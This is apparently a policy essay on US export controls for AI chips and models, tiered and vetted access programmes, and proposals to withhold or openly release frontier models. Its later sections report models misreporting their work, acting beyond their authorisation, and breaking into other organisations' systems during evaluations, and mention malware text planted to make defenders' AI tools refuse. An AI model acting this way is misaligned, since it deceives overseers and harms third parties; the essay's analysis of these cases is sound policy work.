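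An older test applies alongside the new one. BIS says its 2023 rule already required a licence when a restricted company remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements. If a data centre with 600 H100s rents 400 of them to a Chinese company, the rental is well under the new limit of 12,000,000 TPP but exceeds the 50% limit. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 800 to the same company, the rental exceeds the TPP limit but is only 8% of the total.

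BIS's reading of the 2023 rule implies that some data centres have been breaking the law for three years. BIS encourages companies that may have done so to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about these past arrangements contestable, and many operators had assumed that renting was legal.

### Who has to check, and what they have to ask

A chip supplier's duties depend on what it knows, so BIS has set out how it can show that it did not know of a forbidden use. The supplier must find out how the foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS wants the checks to cover ownership so that companies cannot escape the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", as National Law Review quotes it.

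If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives suppliers a strong reason to insist on good records. It may also lead data centres to turn away customers the rule does not exclude, such as a company with one Chinese minority shareholder, to avoid the paperwork. Katten advises operators to ban restricted-country use in their contracts and to refer any large customer with a connection to a restricted country to more senior staff before accepting it.

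According to Jones Day, the rule also requires a licence when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies. Suppose a Singaporean AI company with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a client in Shanghai. The Singaporean company is not restricted, but the arrangement still needs a licence because the work is for the Shanghai client. Without this provision, a restricted company could have paid another company to rent the chips for it.

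Data centre operators remain responsible for who uses their chips after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Norway buys chips for local customers and starts renting them to a Chinese company two years later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its permission. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centres run by American companies are not exempt.

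Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". BIS has not explained what will happen to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for an answer on that date. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists this among several open questions.

BIS has also tried to exempt one harmless use by restricted companies. No licence is needed if the computing power goes only to a commercial recommender system, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts, and the supplier reports the details to BIS. The software must not generate new text, images or other content. Katten warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption by giving such operators only 90 days before they need a licence.

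On paper, this is far more precise than the June order. It gives existing operators time to adjust, screens companies rather than individual people, and lets most European data centres keep buying US chips for their ordinary customers. But it had been in force for only a few weeks by early December 2026, which is too short to know how many bystanders will lose access or how many restricted companies will keep it.

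### Why the rule does not cover questions put to Claude

Section 744.24 governs computing power, not the use of an AI model hosted in the United States. It applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so National Law Review concludes that its text does not cover computing power rented from chips in an American data centre. If that is right, a Chinese company that needs a licensed supplier in Malaysia could rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering this control.

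Someone who sends a question to an American-hosted model is even further outside the rule's scope, because that person does not control what the chips run. As of early December 2026, no published BIS rule appears to cover queries to US-hosted models. The November rule also removed the EAR's classification for model weights.

The boundary is less clear for models that run abroad, such as one that an American developer serves from a data centre in Ireland. The rule covers customers that "provide" models to restricted companies, and BIS could argue that selling a model's answers counts as providing it. Under a narrower reading, a developer provides a model only when it hands over a copy or trains one to order.

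The main barrier to Chinese companies using models hosted in the United States is the provider's own terms. The BIS rule makes it harder for these companies to train a frontier model, while Anthropic's ownership rule is meant to stop them from using an existing one. If another American provider sold to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, no published export rule would clearly forbid the sale, though the government could send that provider an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

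### Countries that are not rivals

Excluding only named rivals is meant above all to leave everyone else's access unchanged. The November rule does not fully do this, because it also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, none of which is under a US arms embargo. BIS added these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent there will end up with restricted companies.

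BIS has reason to suspect several of these countries. As it tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly among importers of the most advanced American AI chips. National Law Review notes that they bought far more than the size of their economies would suggest. Many of the chips may have been bought to rent to Chinese companies, which seemed legal at the time.

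But the new requirement applies whoever the buyer is. A Brazilian bank that wants 50 chips to detect fraud needs a licence even if it has no link to China. Here BIS uses a headquarters test to exempt buyers rather than to exclude them. Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt, so the Brazilian subsidiary of an American bank doesn't need a licence. In exchange, the supplier must send BIS a monthly report, which must include the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the number of chips and their TPP (National Law Review, 2026).

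A supporter of narrow exclusion could reply that a licence requirement can still allow exports. BIS will review applications case by case, considering how well each country enforces its export controls and how closely it works with the agency. Some paperwork for Malaysian buyers may be reasonable if the alternative is letting restricted companies get the chips through Malaysia.

The drawback is that excluding one rival has required increasingly broad controls. The first broad US chip controls, in October 2022, were aimed at China. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how BIS extended licensing to 43 countries a year later to stop companies from routing chips through them. BIS also began to cover less powerful chips. Legal 500 now counts about 45 countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national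 security adviser. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions.

This history suggests that an exclusion aimed at one determined rival is hard to keep narrow. The more effectively export controls block China, the more useful nearby countries become for evading them, and the stronger the case for restricting exports to those countries too. The problem may be less severe for hosted models than for chips, because a provider that discovers a forbidden user can close the account, whereas BIS cannot recall a chip and so has to worry about where each one might go next.

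Even the list of rivals is broader than the argument requires. Country Group D:5 follows US arms embargoes, so it includes Haiti, Somalia and Zimbabwe as well as China and Russia, according to Katten's list of its members. Few companies from the first three countries are likely to want 758 H100s, so including them probably makes little practical difference. But BIS borrowed its list from another policy instead of naming the states whose AI programmes it fears.

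The US has also loosened its restrictions on China itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS has also suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would have applied restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) ties the suspension to a trade truce in which Beijing suspended its limits on rare earth exports.

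Such bargains are hard to reconcile with the claim that these companies are too dangerous to supply. A government can reasonably accept some extra risk in return for minerals it badly needs, but it is then weighing that need against the risk rather than simply keeping a dangerous customer out.

US chip policy has more than two categories of buyer. BIS still presumes that it will deny applications to sell the most powerful chips to China. It considers sales to Malaysia and Brazil case by case, presumes that it will approve most sales to the United Arab Emirates, and lets many European data centres buy without a licence if they keep their restricted customers under the limit.

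## The case for grading access by country and by vetted user

A government or company that considers a model dangerous can give most users a limited version and vetted users the full one, instead of banning the model or selling it to everyone. American chip policy similarly offers different terms to Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and most of Europe.

The argument is easiest to follow in cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who maintain the software and the people who want to break into it. If the developer withholds the model from everyone, hospitals and banks keep running flawed software until somebody else builds a similar model. If the developer sells it to everyone on the same day, attackers can exploit the flaws while defenders are still repairing them.

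Suppose a software company needs 60 days to fix a flaw and install the fix on its customers' machines. If the company and its attackers get the model at the same time and both find the flaw immediately, the attackers have 60 days to exploit it. If the company gets the model 60 days earlier, its customers can have the fix before the attackers get the model. This approach can work even if no restriction lasts long, because it only needs to delay the attackers' access.

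### Why defenders should go first

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, has made the fullest case for this approach. In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) called it "differential access" and described policies that become stricter as a capability becomes more dangerous. IAPS says developers should promote lower-risk cyber capabilities through open access, manage medium-risk ones by controlling distribution and favouring certain defenders, and deny access to the most dangerous ones.

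*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) explains that the order of access matters because AI has so far made flaws much quicker to find but not much quicker to repair. Developers have to test each repair for conflicts with other software, because a bad one can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports. The paper compares the danger to the early months of Covid-19, when patients arrived faster than hospitals could treat them.

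Restricting a model gives society what some researchers call an adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about eight months. The buffer against China may be shorter. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments suggest China either already has models with comparable cyber abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. If it already has them, restricting American models won't delay Chinese intelligence services from getting these abilities, though it may still delay criminals.

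Another argument against giving everyone the same limited version is that the safeguards that stop attackers from writing malware also stop defenders from studying it. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a technology vendor's blog post, claims that some attackers now put text in their malware to make defenders' AI tools refuse to analyse it. The attackers themselves can use jailbroken or open-weight models. If planting such text is common, safeguards that apply equally to everyone could leave defenders worse off than attackers, and a vetted tier would help to correct that.

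### Country tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule

The most detailed plan for grading access by country was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Jake Sullivan defended the rule, though it was much broader than the "small yard with a high fence" he had promised. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) quotes him as saying it would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI globally.

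The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), divided the rest of the world into three groups.

| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence needed for companies headquartered in the group | No licence needed for companies headquartered in the group, if they store the weights securely |
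| Most other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland | BIS would usually approve licences up to a national cap, then deny them | BIS would usually deny a licence |
| Macau and Country Group D:5, including China and Russia | BIS would usually deny a licence | BIS would usually deny a licence |

The cap for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 Nvidia H100 chips. A government could get up to twice as much by giving the United States security assurances.

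In practice the cap was looser than it looked. Any buyer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or 1,699 H100s, without using any of its country's allowance. Companies could also apply to become "validated end users", which had their own allowances. A validated company could have had nearly 320,000 H100s in a single middle-group country by 2027.

To qualify, a company had to have no ties to foreign military intelligence, report its chips and customers to BIS every six months and meet detailed security standards. These included windowless server areas and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The tiers therefore depended on a company's behaviour as well as its home country. The main advantage of grading over exclusion is that it gives a Malaysian data centre, for example, a reason to improve its security.

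The rule also limited where American and allied companies could put their chips. A company with the widest authorisation had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and the 18 partner countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in India, more than India's own cap. An Indian company opening a data centre in Frankfurt would have needed a licence, because the exemption for Germany didn't cover companies headquartered outside the United States and the partner countries.

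Grading by country produced some odd boundaries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, even though all 27 share a single market. Several governments in the middle group objected to their status.

For model weights, the rule created a new export classification, ECCN 4E091. (ECCN stands for Export Control Classification Number, the code BIS uses to identify a controlled item.) It applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. If 10,000 H100s each averaged 8 × 10^14 operations a second, a little under half the chip's 8-bit peak, they would reach this threshold in about 145 days:

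10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 8 × 10^14) = 12,500,000 seconds

BIS exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open-weight model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would apply only to closed models trained with at least that many. The threshold would rise as open-weight models improved, so BIS would not be restricting abilities that anyone could download.

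The Diffusion Rule applied worldwide, but it was less strict than the June 2026 order on Anthropic in two ways. It didn't require a licence for permanent foreign employees to work with controlled weights at American or allied companies, whereas the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. It also left hosted access largely unrestricted. Under BIS's guidelines, validated data centres could sell API access to models, and this would change only if the government imposed equivalent limits on computing power inside the United States. A hospital in Brazil could therefore have used a frontier model through an API, even though a Brazilian company probably couldn't have obtained its weights.

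In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Kharon also quotes BIS's complaint that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Critics had also argued that such broad restrictions would weaken American companies and let competitors fill the gap, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

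The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the Commerce Department finished a formal rulemaking. When BIS removed most of the rule in November 2026, it kept the exception for chip manufacturers and the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster.

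Because the rule never operated, nobody knows whether the caps would have kept chips away from China or whether the prospect of higher allowances would have led the middle group to improve security. Most of the objections to the rule were also predictions.

### Vetted users, from Project Glasswing to GPT-5.6

A country tier gives a hospital and a criminal group in the same city the same access. AI companies have tried to tell such users apart by vetting individual organisations. Their programmes vary in whom they admit and how much they withhold from everyone else.

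| Programme or release | Who gets fuller access | Who decides | What other users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Organisations that find and repair flaws in important software | Anthropic, though the US administration approved a list of members | No Mythos model at first, then Fable 5 from June 2026 |
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Users with authorised defensive work | Anthropic | The same models with ordinary safeguards |
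| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | Verified defenders, in several tiers | OpenAI | Models without the enhanced cyber abilities |
| First release of GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Vetted partners | OpenAI, at the government's request | Earlier models until 9 July 2026 |

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, closely follows an idea that IAPS published in May 2025. Ee and Kraprayoon recall that they proposed small coalitions between AI developers and the organisations whose software many others depend on, naming Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples. All three joined Glasswing at its launch. When one of these organisations fixes a flaw early, the fix can protect millions of people who never use the model.

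Anthropic widened access by adding members and later releasing a public version with stronger safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how a company can offer two tiers without training two models. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Fable 5 switches users to Opus 4.8 in the areas of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation.

At first, Anthropic told Fable 5 users about the switch in every area except distillation. AI researchers objected that Anthropic was giving them a weaker model without their knowledge. Anthropic apologised and made the distillation switches visible on 11 June, two days after the release. Hiding the switch may make it harder for someone copying a model to work around the safeguard, but an honest researcher may then blame the model, or their own experiment, for a poor result.

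OpenAI chose to admit more users and vary their safeguards, an approach it calls "controlled acceleration". Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives qualifying defenders different levels of access to enhanced models, including GPT-5.4-Cyber. Under Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group the full model. A regional hospital or a two-person security firm can get access more easily under OpenAI's approach, but OpenAI has to check many more applicants, and each additional user is another possible source of a leak.

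According to WWT, both Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program make models less likely to refuse tasks such as reverse-engineering malware and checking that a fix works. A developer can thus set different limits for different users of the same model, which is harder to do with chips or published weights.

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 differently, by initially withholding the whole model. It released GPT-5.6 to vetted partners on 26 June 2026, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, and to the public 13 days later, after more testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "this isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" (Hogue-Spears, *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate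 is already built*).

Companies have given some foreign institutions upper-tier access, usually case by case. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute received access to Mythos and in April published an evaluation of how it performed in simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic later offered the model to the EU and reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber and has proposed extending its trusted-access programme to democratic allies over time. Most other governments had no comparable access, although Glasswing's members included foreign companies.

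The British evaluation shows one way to limit the secrecy around restricted models. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that outsiders can't easily check a company's claims about a model they can't use, but an independent institute with full access can check some of those claims and publish what it finds.

### The government's place in the queue

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set out a larger role for the government in staged releases. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

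The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that will receive it early.

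Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. If the government took all 30 and partners then had the model for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6, the public would get it after 43.

The order also tries to help defenders who would struggle to get access on their own. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Stimson Center considers the order's cybersecurity measures vague and notes that the administration proposed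 cutting CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million.

It is unclear whether a developer can safely decline to take part. The order rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing and sets no penalty for refusing. But lawyers writing for Mondaq question how voluntary the review is when the government can also impose export controls. They note that Anthropic showed the government its model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, yet still received the order of 12 June. That experience could make developers more eager to please officials, or convince them that cooperating offers little protection.

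### Weaker versions for foreign customers

Governments could also combine country tiers with the graded safeguards that companies now use. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (*Chicago Policy Review*, 2026) predicts that Washington will let different countries have different versions of the same hosted model. Japan might receive a model a month after American users, while a less trusted country might receive a slower version with fewer tools and closer monitoring. This system would grade what the model could do, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule set limits on how many chips a country could buy and who could hold the weights.

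Arms sales are a rough precedent for grading access by country. The United States has sometimes kept its best weapons for itself and sold allies capable but more controlled alternatives. But a fighter aircraft stays largely the same after delivery, while an American provider can weaken or withdraw a hosted model long after a foreign hospital has come to depend on it.

This makes tiers easier to enforce but less attractive to the countries in them. Chicago Policy Review proposes that the United States and its allies agree in advance on what determines each ally's level of access, when the United States may restrict it, and what protection allies have against sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would report incidents, control their own users and limit onward transfers. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that countries without frontier developers negotiate access guarantees. Countries would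 need these guarantees most in an emergency, when an American government would also be most tempted to break them.

A weaker version must also be better than the alternatives. If the export version of an American model is no more capable than a free Chinese one, a foreign customer has little reason to accept monitoring and the risk of losing access. The gap between frontier and open-weight models therefore limits how far a provider can weaken its exports.

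### Who gets left out, and who chooses

Critics object that tiers favour organisations that are already powerful. The first members of Glasswing were mostly large American companies. A security firm in the programme can build products with a model its smaller competitors can't use, and may keep that advantage after the model becomes public. The Stimson Center argues that restricted access concentrates control over AI in a few companies and US agencies, and reduces competition and transparency.

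It may also leave out many of the defenders who most need help. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that small organisations, local governments and volunteer software maintainers may not have the same tools or expertise as large companies. Repairs by Apple or the Linux Foundation reach many of these people, but only if someone installs them. Giving Apple a better model also doesn't change a default password at a water company. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and systems that nobody had updated.

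The R Street Institute, a think tank, concludes that there are better ways to improve cybersecurity than tiering access, because defenders still have to find and repair flaws. Ee and Kraprayoon partly agree. They compare restricted access to a quarantine, which achieves little unless someone uses the time to develop and distribute a vaccine. They want governments to identify the most exposed defenders, pay for tools that work in places like hospitals and ports, and send engineers to install them. Their plan addresses the complaint about small defenders better than the one about competition, because large companies would still get the models first.

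Both sides care how long the tiers last. The Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for the first Mythos model, but fears it will become normal. The record so far is mixed. The public waited only 13 days for GPT-5.6, but Anthropic still reserved Mythos 5 for selected organisations after Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

Tiers also give the government a say in who can be a customer, as it had when it approved a list of Glasswing members. Officials might use that power to keep out a company with ties to Chinese intelligence, but also to punish one that has criticised them. The Stimson Center takes this risk seriously because the administration had already clashed publicly with Anthropic over military use of Claude.

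Some proposals for reaching more defenders would give the government even more influence. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say that the companies' programmes are too limited and that the administration should lead a federal one. An article in War on the Rocks recommends giving full-strength tools to qualified defenders at federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors. They would get access through a system that verifies users and keeps records for auditors, with a fast route for new users in an emergency.

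Supporters of tiered access can reply that somebody has to decide who gets a dangerous model, and that public criteria and audited decisions would be better than private calls between officials and executives. This is a good argument for a well-designed system, but the executive order doesn't create one. It sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners and relies on a classified test to decide which models it covers. By its own terms, it also creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government, so a company left off a partner list would need another legal ground to challenge the decision.

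## The case for the same terms for all users

Offering everyone the same terms is one way to avoid choosing who gets a dangerous model. On this view, access should depend on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, regardless of a customer's nationality, owners or credentials. A model too dangerous for a software company in Shanghai would therefore also be too dangerous for one in Ohio.

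People who favor the same terms for all users disagree about what to do with a dangerous model. Some would withhold it from everyone, including customers in the developer's own country. Others would sell it to everyone and rely on product safeguards and domestic regulation of the developer.

### Withholding a model from everyone

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. But the model did not always tell users the truth about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe. OpenAI's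 head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Vetting customers would not have solved this problem, because the danger came from the model. A fully vetted hospital would still have received a model that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work. Other companies had similar trouble that summer. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. These break-ins happened during evaluations and involved no hostile customer, so restricting customers by nationality or ownership would not have prevented them.

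Withholding a flawed model from everyone also gives its developer a stronger reason to fix it. If a government bars only Chinese customers, the developer keeps most of its revenue and may leave the flaw alone, whereas under a full ban it earns nothing from the model until the flaw is fixed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made a similar argument. He is open to limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, but prefers blocking new models that lack adequate safeguards because this encourages companies to build safer ones (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

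In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He worried about the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He also feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors.

Amodei believes that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of disaster by giving researchers an extra year or two to study alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these failures directly. A common objection is that researchers wouldn't know what to do with the extra time. Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, because studying alignment with the models of that time would have been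 like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

In November he followed this with an outline for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), one of its five principles would let a regulator stop a company from training or deploying a model that reaches a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. To apply this rule, the regulator would need information about the model but not about its customers.

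Amodei's proposals would treat developers equally, which is different from treating users equally. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", and an OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Reporter.gr wanted policies for the whole industry instead of one company. A law could satisfy both companies and still let every developer refuse Chinese customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China, so he combines a general rule for developers with the exclusion of a named rival.

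### What the 2026 pauses stopped

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new models and, separately, postponed the start of pretraining for its next one. Some news reports mistakenly treated the company's 30 November announcement as a six-week delay to a product. A model that hasn't started pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from large amounts of data, is months away from having any users.

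OpenAI's decisions in September also affected different stages. Days before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it said it would pause training its top models on tasks involving external tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

| Company | What it held back | Who was affected | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | All outside users | No end date announced |
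| OpenAI | Training of its top models on tasks with external tools | Its own developers | Temporarily, with no fixed date |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | The general public | Until its safeguards against misuse improve |
| Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | Its own staff | While it tested the model and strengthened monitoring |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Its own developers | At least six weeks, from November to January |
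| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later models | Its own researchers | 14 days after training |

Halting training takes nothing away from current users, although they may have to wait longer for the next model. If a developer instead withholds an existing model from release, the public can't use it, but the developer can go on training others. Anthropic is continuing smaller internal research projects during its training delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

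Unlike the June order, none of these measures withdrew a model that customers were already using. OpenAI's customers still had GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so a company that had built its products on any of them could continue as before. The 2026 pauses are therefore weak evidence about how customers would cope if a government withdrew a widely used model from everyone.

Anthropic's pause also covered only "general release". That wording allows vetted organisations to receive a new model first, as members of Project Glasswing did with Mythos. A company can therefore offer the public one set of terms while keeping a higher tier for selected partners.

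The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It withheld nothing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, as well as staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI down before deciding whether to do so. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

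### Selling to everyone and relying on safeguards

The case for open access starts with the harm done by shutting foreigners out. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, a Lawfare article, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States should keep its models open to the world and regulate their developers more firmly at home. They say it now does the reverse, restricting foreigners' access while hesitating to regulate developers.

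They think exclusion does more harm than good, though they accept that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give a hostile state real advantages if its safeguards failed. Hundreds of millions of people use commercial AI models, and a sudden cut-off shows foreign governments and companies that depending on American models is risky. They also believe countries benefit from AI mainly by using it widely across their industries, so being first to build the best model matters less than many in Washington suppose.

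Exclusion may also hurt developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would bar most of these companies' engineers from their own models. This overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, but the figure adds to Rozenshtein's worry about shutting out the people who repair safeguards.

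Their proposal depends on domestic regulation strong enough to replace exclusion. Opponents of such regulation often say it would put the United States at a disadvantage because China won't regulate its own companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser answer that China already requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers a generative AI model to the public. More than 700 models had completed registration by the end of 2025, and Chinese developers continued to advance quickly.

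China's review process is good evidence that an AI industry can move fast with some review before release. It is weaker evidence about the kind of review that open access would need, because Chinese officials use the process partly to control content, and a system that approves hundreds of models may not show what happens when a regulator blocks the most capable one.

Open access also fits the American aim of getting other countries to use American technology. CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, says the Trump administration's original goal was to make American technology indispensable. The June order worked against this goal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then proposed privileged access for "trusted partners", but CEPA warns that this would make access a favour Washington could withdraw. If everyone had the same terms, a Brazilian hospital would have more reason to trust an American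 supplier, because Washington could not end the hospital's access without also cutting off hospitals in Ohio.

Not all supporters of wide adoption think it outweighs the danger. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, sees a trade-off between bringing allies into the American technology system and the risk of sharing the most powerful models. He says officials are improvising with export controls because there is no comprehensive federal law. Clear domestic rules wouldn't remove the trade-off, but companies and foreign customers would know in advance how the government intended to handle it.

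Fable 5 illustrates how open access could work in practice. Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and analysed patterns of misuse afterwards. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It set the classifiers strictly, accepting that they would block more harmless requests than at any earlier launch, so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. When the model returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

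A provider can deal with distillation in a similar way, by slowing or closing any account that sends millions of systematic queries, whether it belongs to a Chinese company or an American one. Someone trying to copy the model might spread the queries over many accounts, but they could do the same under a rule based on ownership.

Safeguards of this kind will not always be good enough. In November, Anthropic found that its classifiers fell short of the standard it wanted for more capable models, and it paused general release until they improved. A single policy can therefore have two stages, in which a developer withholds a model until its safeguards are good enough and then opens it to all users.

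Classifiers work best when the danger comes from what a user asks for. They are less suited to a fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's, because a model that exceeds its permissions can do so while working on an ordinary request. The case for withholding such a model from everyone is much stronger.

### What equal terms avoid, and what they still require

Neither approach requires the identity checks that Anthropic could not carry out in June. A rival country would also find it harder to see equal terms as an attack, since its companies lose nothing that other companies keep. Its reaction to equal terms alone has not yet had a fair test. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's Global Times accusing Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. But Amodei had combined his call for a general slowdown with support for limits on China's access to chips and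 chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Equal terms still require someone to judge how dangerous a model is. The dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak showed how far a developer and a government can disagree about this. If a regulator misjudges the danger, the mistake also affects more people than it would under a narrow restriction, because everyone either loses a useful model or gets a harmful one.

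Amodei would require companies to assess risks before they train, use or release a frontier model, and to accept testing by the government or licensed outsiders. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports these requirements but doubts that they are strong enough. A company could satisfy the law with a reassuring risk report without taking the assessment seriously. Outside tests also achieve little unless a bad result has consequences, so their value depends largely on whether the regulator is willing to block a large company's model.

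### The cost to harmless users

Withholding a model from everyone also denies it to people who would never misuse it. For example, an accountant who wanted GPT-6.1 Astra to reconcile a year of invoices had to do without it.

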